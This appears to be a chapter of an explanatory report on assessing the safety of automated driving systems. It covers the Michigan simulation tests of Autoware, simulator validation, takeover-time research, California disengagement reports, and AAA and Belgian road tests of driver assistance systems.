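*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports how the University of Michigan group tried out its method on real software. The group mainly tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in a simulation of the university's test track, in daylight and at up to 30 mph. The results therefore provide some evidence about unsupervised driving in town, but not on a motorway.

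The assessment has two tests. The first resembles a human driving test and covers 14 skills, such as responding to a cut-in or turning right. For the cut-in, the researchers took 11,701 real examples from a public dataset and graded every combination of gap and speed difference by how hard the car would have to brake. They excluded trivial and impossible cases and chose 36 of the rest, favoring the difficult ones. The 14 skills had 783 cases in total. Each case ran three times, and the system failed a skill if it had a single collision.

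Autoware passed 6 of the 14. This is a selection:

| Situation | Runs | Share that ended in a collision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another car cuts in | 108 | 0% |
| A pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk | 150 | 0% |
| The system turns left across oncoming traffic | 273 | 3% |
| An oncoming car turns left in front of the system | 297 | 56% |
| An oncoming car drifts into the lane | 153 | 71% |
| A pedestrian crosses without a crosswalk | 99 | 79% |

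The system passed every cut-in test by avoiding a collision, but it overreacted in 81% of the runs. On a real road, a car that brakes too hard may be hit from behind.

The grades also depend on how one measures difficulty. A car that braked at once would need to slow by only 1.9 metres per second squared to avoid the 8-metre cut-in above, so the researchers would class that cut-in as low-risk. UNECE's first driver model crashes in the same cut-in. The results differ mainly because only UNECE's scale allows for a reaction time.

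The researchers chose the number of cases to reach 95% confidence in each skill. That confidence depends on their assumption that a car that avoids a collision in one case will also avoid one in similar cases. This is plausible for braking, since a car that copes with 11 metres will normally cope with 12, but it is less plausible for software errors, as the second test showed.

In the second test, the system drove about 3,500 laps through simulated traffic, with importance sampling to make dangerous moments more frequent. The estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times that of human drivers in Michigan. In one small roundabout, the system got stuck after another car edged in, but only when the two cars were in a very particular relative position. Tests of similar cases could easily have missed this error. The developers fixed it after the researchers reported it.

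The crash rate depends heavily on how realistic the simulated traffic is. The researchers gave simulated drivers a small chance of overlooking a neighbouring vehicle and adjusted these chances until the mix of crashes resembled the real one. Their simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the crash records. Because the researchers had tuned the model to crash statistics, this close match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. They had no real data to compare with the simulated traffic density and speeds.

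Liu and colleagues also gave the software the exact positions of all other road users, so the simulation did not test whether sensors would detect them. The crash rate covers only errors in planning and decisions, and the same software with real sensors would probably do worse. The researchers acknowledge this limit and the difficulty of simulating human behaviour over long periods. Their 14 skills don't cover all town driving, and only one, stopping at a traffic light, tests whether the system obeys traffic law.

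The researchers also tested two real cars. A Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, a driver assistance system, faced a turning dummy car and a dummy child stepping into the road. It passed all ten runs. Even if those runs had been a random sample, ten passes would be compatible with a failure rate of one in four, at 95% confidence. The researchers say they wanted to show that the method works on a track, and ten runs are enough for that. The other car, a Lincoln with Autoware, drove on the empty track among virtual cars. It braked for one that ran a red light but still hit it.

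### Checking the simulator

A simulated result is only as accurate as the simulator. In the 11-metre cut-in, UNECE's first driver had one metre to spare. If the simulator lets a car brake 0.2 seconds earlier than it would on the road, it adds 1.1 metres to the car's margin, enough to make a collision look like a near miss.

An annex to UNECE Regulation 171 sets out how to check a simulator. The regulation covers driver assistance systems, but most of the checks would suit an eyes-off system equally well. The maker first states the simulation's purpose, its assumptions and the range of scenarios it covers. Verification then establishes whether the programmers implemented their model correctly, which includes looking for numerical errors. In the cut-in, for example, a simulator with 0.1-second steps moves the two cars 0.56 metres closer at each step, which is half the margin. The maker also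 varies the inputs to learn which affect the result most.

To validate the simulator, the maker runs the same scenarios in it and on a track, then compares measurements such as the detection rate, the positions of the cars and the moment braking starts. These scenarios should cover as much of the intended range as possible, so that people can trust the simulator in scenarios nobody has driven. The maker then estimates how uncertain the results are and adds a safety margin. For example, if the simulated braking may start up to 0.2 seconds earlier than in reality, a simulated near miss of less than 1.1 metres shouldn't count as a pass.

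The authority's assessor audits the documents and may test the complete simulator. If the simulator's results don't match the physical tests well enough, the assessor may ask the maker to repeat the simulations or the physical tests. But UNECE uses "should" for nearly all of this. The maker also proposes and justifies its own tolerance for the mismatch, so the strength of the check depends largely on whether the assessor is willing to challenge that tolerance.

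A simulator can reproduce individual runs well and still give the wrong failure rate. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose comparing the failure rates. In their worked example, a car drives 500 real scenarios, chosen as they would occur on the road, and has 17 near misses, or 3.4%. In 2,000 simulated scenarios it has 45, or 2.25%. The assessor wants 95% confidence that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other, but these results give only 83% confidence. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises the confidence to 91%. After the engineers improve the simulator, the car has 58 near misses in 2,000 simulated runs, which just meets the 95% requirement.

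The maker now runs the improved simulator 50,000 times and gets a rate of 2.83%, with a narrow range of 2.7% to 3.0%. But the simulator may be off by two percentage points in either direction, so the real rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 5.0%. The usual formula already gave a range of 1.8% to 5.0% for the original 500 real scenarios. The 50,000 simulated runs have not lowered the upper limit, which is what matters for safety. Additional real driving would have helped more, because it would have allowed a tighter check of the simulator.

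The example uses near misses because they are common. For failures as rare as those of a good eyes-off system, the method would need different statistics, which Zhao and colleagues leave to future work. They also point out that a simulator can produce the correct failure rate even when the simulated car fails in different situations from the real one.

### From a pass rate to a failure rate

Makers often report what share of possible scenarios their tests have covered. Zhao and colleagues argue that such coverage does not establish the remaining risk, and so gives no good reason to stop testing at any particular point. A system can be tested once in every type of scenario and still have a high failure rate in the most common one.

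They also dispute that scenario tests are always better at finding the faults that matter. They cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many such faults hardly makes a system safer.

Whether scenario tests or ordinary driving will find a fault sooner depends on how common the affected situation is on the road. Suppose a fault affects 1% of cut-ins and nothing else. A maker can either run 1,000 tests, spread evenly over ten types of scenario, or observe 1,000 situations on the road. The scenario tests include 100 cut-ins and have a 63% chance of revealing the fault. If cut-ins make up 1% of the situations on the road, ordinary driving has a 10% chance. If they make up half, it has a 99% chance, while 900 of the scenario tests cover situations the fault doesn't affect.

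The frequency of each situation also determines what a pass rate means for safety. Zhao and colleagues write the overall probability of failure as a weighted sum. Per kilometre, it extends the earlier formula for missed lorries to every scenario:

failure rate = sum over all scenarios of (encounters per km × probability of failure per encounter)

Scenario tests supply the second factor. A system that fails in one of every 100 short-gap cut-ins and one of every 100,000 long-gap cut-ins would pass 99.5% of the runs in a test with equal numbers of both.

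| | Busy city motorway | Quiet rural motorway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short-gap cut-ins | One per 1,000 km | One per 100,000 km |
| Long-gap cut-ins | One per 10 km | One per 100 km |
| Pass rate in the test | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Failures on the road | One per 91,000 km | One per 5 million km |

The frequencies are invented, but the problem is general. The same system, with the same pass rate, fails 55 times as often on one road as on the other. The maker could also raise the pass rate to 99.9% without changing the car by adding easy cases to the test. In the first test of the Michigan assessment, 78% of the runs ended without a collision, and nobody could have derived the crash rate of one per 332 miles from that figure.

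Makers have to get the frequencies from records of real driving, which contain the least data on the most dangerous situations. The 11,701 recorded cut-ins describe ordinary ones well, but under the zero-failure rule, a kind that is absent from them could still be as common as one in 3,900 cut-ins. A car that meets a cut-in every 10 km could then face this kind every 39,000 km, which is far too often to ignore in an eyes-off system.

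The frequencies also depend on how the system drives. In Lexploria's copy of the original Regulation 157, the minimum distance to the car ahead at 60 km/h is 26.7 metres. In dense traffic, other drivers may well move into that gap, so records of people who follow more closely would understate how often cars cut in front of the system. Roadworks and new junctions also change the frequencies, even if the software stays the same.

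## Experiments on whether drivers can take over in time

A scenario test can show whether a car brakes in time when another car cuts in. When the car prompts the driver to take over, the outcome also depends on the driver, who may be writing a message. The failure rate of an eyes-off car therefore depends partly on how reliably drivers take over.

The system has to recognise early enough that it needs the driver, request a takeover and get a competent response. The first step can fail. In real-vehicle tests reported in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars requested a takeover only about half a second before leaving their lane, which hardly gives even an attentive driver time to respond.

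If the request does come in time, it can still end in a crash in two ways:

crashes per request = share unanswered × crashes per unanswered request + share answered × crashes per takeover

Suppose, with invented figures, that a system issues one request per 100 km and drivers fail to answer one in 500. When nobody answers, the car stops by itself, and one in 1,000 of these stops ends in a crash. When drivers do answer, one takeover in 100,000 ends in a crash. Unanswered requests then cause one crash per 50 million km, while takeovers cause one per 10 million km. A maker therefore can't count every answered request as a success. Once the driver has taken over, the automated driving system no longer controls the car, and only aids such as emergency braking remain.

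### Ten seconds in metres

If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, UNECE Regulation 157 normally requires the system to keep driving for at least ten seconds before it begins to stop the car. The request must become more insistent within four seconds, with a vibration or similar signal the driver can feel. When the system stops the car, it should normally brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

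| | At 60 km/h | At 130 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance before the request escalates (4 seconds at most) | 67 m | 144 m |
| Distance before the car may begin to stop (10 seconds at least) | 167 m | 361 m |
| Braking distance at 4 metres per second squared | 35 m | 163 m |
| From the request to a standstill | about 200 m | about 520 m |

The distances assume that the car holds its speed until it begins to stop, although it may slow down earlier.

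The ten seconds do not guarantee ten seconds' warning of a hazard. For an event known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there. For an unplanned event, such as missing lane markings, it must come as soon as the system detects the problem, however close that is. If the sensors first detect roadworks from 200 metres away, a car travelling at 130 km/h will reach them in 5.5 seconds. If the driver is slow to respond, the system has to handle the roadworks itself. UNECE requires the system to be able to stop before a blocked lane at all its operating speeds. After a severe failure, for example of the brakes, the car may begin to stop at once, and UNECE accepts that the system may then no longer meet the regulation's requirements.

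The system must also check that the driver is able to respond. It needs at least two signs from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. Without them, it warns the driver and issues a takeover request at most 15 seconds later. A driver who fell asleep just after giving both signs could therefore sleep for 45 seconds before the request, while the car travelled 1.6 km at 130 km/h. A driver who is reading counts as available the whole time, because blinking shows that a person is awake but not whether they know what the traffic is doing.

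### How long drivers take

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request, or from the event that makes a takeover necessary, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), the largest meta-analysis, covers 520 average times from 129 studies, almost all in driving simulators. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when the request included a sound or vibration, and when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. They responded more slowly when they were holding a device or doing something that needed their eyes, as many people would in an eyes-off car. Age had no consistent effect.

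*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, reports average takeover times ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. It found no agreement on one takeover time for all situations. Much of the range comes from what experimenters asked participants to do. In one experiment cited by Zhang and colleagues, participants braked for a conspicuous red stop sign after an average of 0.87 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.24 seconds. In another, participants given a 60-second countdown took an average of 19.8 seconds, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds.

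Drivers also take longer when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues report the averages that Eriksson and Stanton found for the most common time budgets, meaning the time from the request to the point where the system can no longer cope:

| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s |
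| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s |

A driver who has a minute to take over may finish reading a paragraph first, so a slow response doesn't prove that the driver could not have been faster. Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so.

Takeover times in newer experiments mostly fall within the same range. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, 30 people each drove 18 simulated scenarios and took over in 3.12 seconds on average (standard deviation 0.62). Times also depend on how a takeover is defined. In *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, participants watched videos, or read news and sent messages, and had five seconds' warning. Timing stopped when they pressed a "takeover" button, which is much easier than steering round an obstacle.

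It is hard to know how far takeover times measured in simulators apply to real roads. The 2025 review warns that times in the two settings can differ substantially. In at least one comparison, drivers responded faster on the road, according to Bazilinskyy and colleagues, perhaps because a real crash could hurt them. But participants in either setting usually know the experiment is about takeovers, and they may get several requests in an hour. Their situation differs from that of an owner who has been reading at the wheel for weeks without a request.

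### The slowest drivers

The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds is well under ten seconds, but it doesn't show how many drivers need more than ten, and those drivers account for most of the unanswered requests. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020), a set of slides based on the meta-analysis, notes that individual times could be much longer than the averages and that collisions are outliers in the distribution.

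Most drivers take over in a similar amount of time, but a few are far slower. Eriksson and Stanton measured takeover times of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent, according to *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026). Some of the slow drivers were probably in no hurry. But in a real car, a driver has to look up to find out whether the takeover is urgent, and one who assumes it isn't may look up late.

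In the studies that reported both, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean take-over time was about 12% higher than the median. We can roughly estimate how much the slowest responses matter by assuming that individual times follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for skewed response times, with the same ratio of mean to median.

| Average takeover time | Drivers who need more than 7 s | Drivers who need more than 10 s |
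| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.72 s | 1.4% | 0.16% |
| 4 s | 8% | 1.6% |
| 5.44 s | 22% | 6.6% |

Doubling the average response time makes responses slower than ten seconds about 40 times as common. The shape of the curve matters even more. If the times in the first row followed a symmetrical bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation, fewer than one driver in ten million would need more than ten seconds, instead of one in 600.

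Nobody has measured the tail well enough to choose between such curves. Many of the studies in the meta-analysis had about 20 participants. Even if all 20 take over in time, one driver in seven could still be too slow, at 95% confidence. By the zero-failure rule, a maker would need about 1,800 timely responses and no late ones to show that fewer than one driver in 600 is late. Each response would have to come from a different person, because participants get faster with practice. The slowest drivers on the road may also be people whom experimenters seldom recruit. *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, a review of the research, lists fatigue and alcohol among the factors that affect how well people drive after a takeover.

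### Taking the wheel before understanding the scene

A driver can grab the wheel within a second of a loud noise, but to drive safely they also need to know where the other cars are, how fast they are moving and why the system is handing back control. The UNECE rules partly recognise this. If a driver responds to a takeover request by gripping the wheel, the system may switch off only if it also detects that the driver is attentive, for example by looking mainly at the road ahead. Drivers can also override the system by steering, or by braking while holding the wheel. But a driver who looked up half a second ago may not have noticed a car in the mirror.

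Some experiments measure how well drivers respond as well as how fast. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* reports that when Sanghavi and colleagues varied the amount of warning, drivers reacted fastest with three seconds but most safely with seven. In the 30-person simulator experiment, the distance to the car ahead and that car's acceleration had no significant effect on reaction time, but they did affect how long drivers then needed to control their own car. A manufacturer that reported only reaction times would have missed the difference between the easy and hard scenarios.

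Recovery can take longer than the ten seconds in the UN rules. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite a study on public roads by Pipkorn and colleagues, in which drivers' attention to the road ahead took at least 15 seconds to return to the level of normal manual driving. A car at 130 km/h travels about 540 metres in that time. Drivers may be looking at the mirrors or the dashboard for good reasons, so they aren't necessarily dangerous for those 15 seconds. Still, a maker's tests should continue after the moment of takeover.

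Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers of cars with driver assistance systems. They reviewed 6,206 in which the driver was simply keeping to the lane or following another car. In 2,031 of these, the car was closing in on the one ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of those cases, the minimum time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

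These figures show that a takeover doesn't end the danger, even when the drivers were supposed to be watching the road and had often begun to brake or steer before the system switched off. A driver who has been reading is less prepared to take over. The figures don't show that the drivers made things worse, because drivers tend to intervene when a gap is already shrinking, and no car can stop it shrinking instantly.

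### Eight driving assessors in a traffic jam

Bazilinskyy and colleagues studied how a driving test should assess people who use automated lane keeping. Ten professional assessors from the Dutch driver testing organisation took part, and their job included training new examiners. The researchers excluded two from the analysis because of problems with the sound recordings. The remaining eight were experts in driving but not experienced users of automated lane keeping.

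Each assessor sat in the back of a Renault Espace, behind a dummy steering wheel and a screen that showed the road ahead. A hidden professional driver in the front imitated an automated system in traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The experimenters told the assessors that they didn't have to watch the road while the system was active, and asked them to think aloud. The experimenters triggered takeover requests from a concealed keyboard, and assessors took over by pressing two buttons on the wheel.

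The assessors received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent requests, about one every seven minutes. They also took over 43 times without a request, often because the system left large gaps or held up traffic behind. With few exceptions, such as when one briefly checked his phone, they kept watching the road and mirrors. "Hands-off, brain-off; for me that doesn't work," one said. They behaved much like drivers supervising a Level 2 system, although the experimenters had released them from that task.

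Their comments also show how a quick response can come before understanding. One assessor saw the red screen and reached for the buttons automatically, although he thought he might not have been ready. Others took over and then wondered why the system had asked. (Some requests had no visible cause, because the experimenters could issue them at random.)

A maker that tested its handover only on assessors like these would learn little about drivers who look away. One assessor attributed his alertness to his profession, and another said ordinary drivers would probably check their mirrors less. Talking about the traffic must also have helped the assessors keep their attention on it. They used the system for little more than an hour on average, with frequent interruptions, and Bazilinskyy and colleagues suggest it may be easier under such conditions to keep watching than to switch attention back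 and forth. The researchers present the assessors' behaviour as a standard for driving tests, not a prediction of what most people will do. The study also did not measure how well the assessors would have driven after taking over, because the hidden driver controlled the car throughout.

### Complacency and the thousandth stop sign

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they couldn't automate. The operator has to watch a machine that rarely fails, which people do badly, and then take over in a difficult moment with skills they no longer practise.

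Koopman applies this to supervised driving with the example of a car's thousandth stop sign. If the car stopped at only half the signs, its driver would be ready to brake at every one or would switch the system off. After 999 successful stops, hardly any driver would be ready to brake. Koopman expects the complacency that drivers learn from these successes to be specific, so that a driver whose car handles traffic lights well but struggles at motorway exits will relax at the lights and stay alert at the exits.

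The evidence mostly supports the general idea. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite a study by Sanbonmatsu and colleagues in which people new to Level 2 systems used them on real roads for an extended period. Over time, the drivers reported doing more things unrelated to driving and feeling less uncomfortable about not watching the system closely. Zhang and colleagues found that people respond faster after an earlier takeover, which also fits because it suggests that surprise slows them down.

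Neither result shows how drivers respond when a system fails at the thousandth stop sign after handling 999 correctly. Drivers' reports of their own attention are weaker evidence than how quickly they brake when the system fails, and most experiments are too short for drivers to develop much trust in the system. Testing 30 people on one failure each after 999 successes would take 500 hours of driving at one stop sign a minute, which is expensive but possible. For a motorway system that makes one dangerous error per 2,000 hours, the same test would take about 60,000 hours, and the size of the effect at that level of reliability remains a guess.

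The Mountain View crash doesn't quite fit the theory either. By Koopman's account, the driver should have learned from the earlier swerve to be alert at that exit. Perhaps days without a swerve had reassured him, or perhaps he was absorbed in the game.

Drivers can also be inattentive because they misunderstand the system. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,260 owners of Tesla, General Motors, Ford and Nissan cars with partial automation. Many whose systems required hands on the wheel thought they could drive hands-free for long periods, while some with hands-free systems thought they couldn't. In a car that offers both supervised and eyes-off driving, drivers could also be confused about which one is active.

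### Whether eyes-off driving is workable for people

Defenders of eyes-off driving can accept all of this and argue that the dangerous system is the one that relies on people to watch for rare errors, because people are bad at it. With an eyes-off system, the driver doesn't have to stay vigilant but has to respond to a signal they can hear and feel, which people do much better than noticing a silent drift towards a barrier. The finding that sound and vibration speed up takeovers supports this argument.

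This reply is good but incomplete. It deals with the need to keep watching, yet a driver who has been reading still has to work out what is happening and may be out of practice. It also holds only if a signal comes.

Koopman (2021) disputes that assumption in *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles*. Under SAE International's definition of Level 3, the system need not give a warning or time to take over if part of the car breaks in a way that should be evident to the driver. Koopman says that a failure evident to an engineer may mean nothing to an ordinary driver. He has seen people drive on with a flat tyre or smoke pouring from the engine, even without a film to distract them. A driver who does feel a wheel come off in fast, dense traffic will probably hit another car before understanding what happened. He calls it "a recipe for tragic loss events" to tell drivers that the car drives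 itself while expecting them to react instantly to some failures.

UNECE's Regulation 157 answers part of this objection because it requires more than SAE International's definition does. The system must request a takeover as soon as it detects any failure that prevents it from meeting the requirements. The regulation also allows the car to begin stopping at once after a severe vehicle failure, such as a sudden loss of tyre pressure. Neither measure helps if the system doesn't detect the failure or its camera misses a lorry.

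Koopman sees three ways to make Level 3 safe. The maker can monitor drivers closely enough to ensure that they can react to failures, which takes away much of the freedom of eyes-off driving. It can restrict the system to conditions where stopping in the lane is acceptably safe, and make the car detect every relevant failure and stop even if the driver is asleep. Or it can build a Level 4 system.

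In 2021, Koopman thought the UN rules, which then covered only traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, were heading for the restricted version. He considered ten seconds clearly too short for a driver to take over in complex situations at higher speeds. A car that stops in its lane is also much more dangerous when traffic is moving at 130 km/h than in a jam, where the cars behind are slow and close to stopping anyway. UNECE therefore requires that systems operating above 60 km/h can change lanes during the stop, so that the car can reach a hard shoulder if there is one and the way is clear.

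According to Bazilinskyy and colleagues, some makers have since paused their Level 3 systems, citing low demand, expensive hardware and narrow operating conditions. Some plan to return to Level 3 or go straight to Level 4. Bazilinskyy and colleagues think that frequent takeover requests and the difficulty of keeping drivers suitably engaged contributed to these setbacks. The pauses are evidence about what customers will pay for, but they don't show that drivers failed to take over safely.

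In experiments, most drivers respond to a clear request to take over within a few seconds, so it is not absurd to expect this of a driver who isn't watching the road. But nobody has shown that the slowest one in a thousand will respond in time, or that a driver who has been reading for an hour will understand a busy motorway ten seconds after looking up. A maker can rely on Level 3 drivers most safely in slow traffic or beside an empty hard shoulder, where an unanswered request causes little more than a delay.

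## What road records show with and without a supervising driver

When a driver supervises an automated system, the crash record reflects how well the two perform together. A system that makes one dangerous error every 20,000 km crashes once every 2 million km if its drivers catch 99% of its errors, and once every 20,000 km if they catch none.

Nobody can work back from that record to the system's own error rate without knowing how many errors the drivers caught. Very different systems can produce the same record:

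| Dangerous errors | Share that drivers catch | Crashes with supervision | Crashes without supervision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One per 2,000 km | 99.9% | One per 2 million km | One per 2,000 km |
| One per 20,000 km | 99% | One per 2 million km | One per 20,000 km |
| One per 200,000 km | 90% | One per 2 million km | One per 200,000 km |
| One per 2 million km | None | One per 2 million km | One per 2 million km |

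A maker can't assume that drivers catch a high share of errors, because some drivers catch nothing for minutes at a time. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that NBC News found 43 videos of Tesla owners asleep or otherwise distracted at the wheel. The videos show that this happens, but not how often.

Comparing a supervised fleet with other cars measures the combined performance of the system and its drivers, even if the comparison accounts for every difference in roads, traffic and weather. Learning about the system alone requires looking at the errors that drivers corrected.

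### Counting interventions

A driver may intervene because the car is about to hit something, because it has stopped in a queue and doesn't set off again, or because the driver is nervous, and a count of interventions combines all three.

AAA, the American motoring organisation, tested five cars with driver assistance systems in heavy traffic for its *ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025). Test drivers pressed a button whenever they had to take over or the system behaved abnormally, and described aloud what had happened. Cameras and pedal sensors recorded each event, and AAA's staff reviewed the recordings. AAA rotated the drivers through the cars because some people tolerate more than others.

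| What the system did | Events | Events in which the driver intervened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responded poorly to a car cutting in | 199 | 179 |
| Kept poorly to the centre of the lane | 151 | 110 |
| Did not set off again after a stop | 71 | 71 |
| Switched off its steering or speed control | 57 | 55 |
| Braked too little | 43 | 30 |
| Other | 12 | 6 |
| Total | 533 | 451 |

The drivers had to intervene every time the car failed to set off again, but a car that stays stopped in a queue is mostly a nuisance. The lane-keeping events ranged from driving slightly off-centre to steering out of the lane towards other vehicles. So the 451 interventions include some dangerous errors, but we can't tell how many from the total.

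The result also depends on what counts as an event. Two of the five cars allowed hands-off driving, and they issued 126 requests for drivers to put their hands back on the wheel. AAA did not count these requests as events, because the steering and speed control kept working and the hands-on cars have nothing comparable. That is reasonable, but it makes a big difference. Without the requests, the hands-off cars went 11.5 km between events, about three times as far as the hands-on cars, which went 3.8 km. With the requests counted, the hands-off cars would have gone 5.0 km, only about a third farther than the hands-on cars.

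AAA at least applied one rule to all five cars. Makers that publish their own counts each choose their own rule.

### California's disengagement reports

For years the best-known public counts came from California, which required companies testing automated cars on its roads to report their distance driven and their disengagements every year. Journalists could easily use these figures to rank the companies.

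Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, analysed the reports for September 2014 to November 2016. Twelve manufacturers had driven 144 cars for 1.8 million km and reported 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents. The distance per disengagement in the later of the two reporting periods varied enormously:

| Company | Distance driven | Disengagements | Distance per disengagement |
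| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | 1,023,000 km | 123 | 8,300 km |
| Nissan | 6,600 km | 29 | 230 km |
| GM Cruise | 15,700 km | 149 | 105 km |
| Tesla | 890 km | 182 | 4.9 km |
| Mercedes-Benz | 1,080 km | 336 | 3.2 km |
| Bosch | 1,580 km | 1,442 | 1.1 km |

Waymo's cars were probably better than Bosch's, but they were very unlikely to be 7,000 times better. Bosch and GM Cruise classed all their disengagements as planned tests, though Banerjee and colleagues think the companies planned the tests but the disengagements occurred naturally. Each company also used its own format, and only some recorded the weather or the type of road. Waymo's distance per disengagement had quadrupled since the earlier period, which could reflect better software, easier routes or drivers who waited longer before taking over.

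Disengagement totals count every return to manual driving equally, but for eyes-off driving it matters whether the system or the driver initiated it. Banerjee and colleagues distinguish disengagements that the system initiates from those that the driver initiates, often as a precaution. In one Volkswagen entry, the system requested a takeover after an internal check found a computer error. A driver who was reading might have responded to that request. In one Nissan entry, the car had not detected the vehicle ahead and the driver took over. Nothing in the entry suggests that the system gave a warning, so a driver who was reading would probably not have noticed the error before a collision.

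An intervention does not always prevent a crash. A Waymo prototype in Mountain View had planned to yield to a pedestrian but did not stop, so its test driver took control as a precaution. Another car was yielding in front, and the driver could do little except brake. A vehicle changing lanes behind the prototype then rear-ended it.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) says that California's Department of Motor Vehicles describes disengagement reports as records of each company's own activity, not as comparisons between companies. The reports left out driving in other states, on private land and in simulation, so a company could do its hardest testing there without reporting it. California has since adopted rules that extend safety reporting beyond disengagements, which makes comparisons with earlier years even harder.

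Lin and colleagues argue that an accurate count can still be poor evidence for a particular claim. A disengagement does not necessarily mean there was danger, and a total means little without the distance driven and the conditions. The companies also decide what to record. A company could have improved its figure by telling its test drivers to wait longer before intervening, which would have made the tests more dangerous.

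Regardless of the total, engineers can still use the reports to learn about specific faults, such as a car's failure to detect the vehicle ahead. Lin and colleagues themselves defend using such data for monitoring. They make an argument about method and do not offer a better estimate of any company's error rate.

### Replaying an intervention

To find out how many interventions corrected a dangerous error, engineers have to determine what would have happened if the driver had done nothing. They can replay the recording up to the moment the driver acted, then let the software continue in a simulation without the driver's braking or steering.

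Suppose a car is closing in on slower traffic at 10 metres per second, and the test driver brakes when the gap is 30 metres. If the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks by 8.3 metres before the car matches the traffic's speed, so the software had another 2.2 seconds to start braking. If the software brakes after one second in the simulation, the driver only braked early. If it never brakes, the car hits the traffic at a speed difference of 36 km/h, and the driver corrected a dangerous error.

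Suppose that test drivers intervene 500 times in 100,000 km, and that five of the 500 replays end in a collision. The system then makes about one dangerous error per 20,000 km. If the same cars crash once per 2 million km under supervision, the drivers catch about 99% of the errors. In principle, a maker can use this method to fill in the missing columns of the table at the start.

The simulation is least reliable after the point where the driver's action is removed. The simulated car then goes where the real one never went, so the recorded images no longer match what its cameras would have captured. Engineers have to construct new images, or leave the cameras out of the test and give the software the positions of the other vehicles. The reactions of other road users are harder to simulate. If they follow their recorded paths, a cyclist who would have swerved out of the way gets hit, while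 a car behind that slowed because the test driver braked may keep a safe distance it would not have kept without that braking. If a different assumption about these reactions turns five collisions into ten, the estimated error rate doubles.

Engineers can check such a replay against events in which the driver did not intervene, as in 82 of AAA's 533 events. They could cut the recording of such an event at the point where a more cautious driver would have braked, simulate the rest, and compare the result with what happened. This would test the replay only on fairly mild cases, because drivers rarely let more serious ones continue.

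A replay also can't include an error that the driver missed and that happened to cause no harm. Outside researchers usually can't run a replay because they would need the maker's software and recordings. Lin and colleagues describe this as a tension between access and independence, because the people with the best evidence also have an interest in the result.

### Independent road tests of assistance systems

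Outsiders can still test the cars themselves, as AAA did in October 2024 on motorways around Los Angeles, on weekdays and at an average speed of 34 km/h. Drivers covered a total of 2,749 km in five cars and intervened once every 6.1 km, or about every 11 minutes. They intervened every 4.4 km in the hands-on cars (a Honda, a Mazda and a Volkswagen) and every 13.7 km in the hands-off cars (a Ford and a Lexus).

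All the cars drove the same routes at the same time, which makes this a much better comparison than California's. It still doesn't show that hands-off systems are better in general, because it included only two of them, and they work only on roads in their makers' maps. The results also depend on the settings. AAA set four of the five cars to their shortest following distance because too many drivers had cut in when the gaps were larger. The Lexus was fixed at its second-shortest distance.

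Slow motorway traffic is also where regulators first allowed eyes-off driving. None of these five cars is sold for that purpose, and their intervention rates may explain why. Even if only one in 100 interventions in the hands-off cars prevented a crash, those cars would crash about once every 1,400 km without supervision, or once every 40 hours in traffic like this.

AAA also noticed that drivers could miss the icons and sounds signaling that a function had switched off, particularly while they were looking at the road. Drivers who missed them believed the car was still steering after it had returned control to them.

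In July 2026 Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety, drove a new Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving for about 400 km over three days. The roads were dry, and the group had turned off the two functions that let the car exceed the speed limit it has recognised. Auto.cz's *Letní test FSD v Belgii ukázal problémy s dodržováním rychlostního limitu* describes the test.

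The car exceeded the speed limit on 16 of 29 stretches of 30 km/h road in the Brussels region. Its peak speed on those 16 averaged 44 km/h, which some reports misstate as its average speed. Braking from 44 km/h takes more than twice the distance it takes from 30. The car also exceeded the limit in 5 of 12 residential zones limited to 20 km/h. It did not show the correct limit on any of the six cycle streets, and it tried several times to overtake cyclists there, which Belgian law forbids. The supervising driver had to stop some of these attempts.

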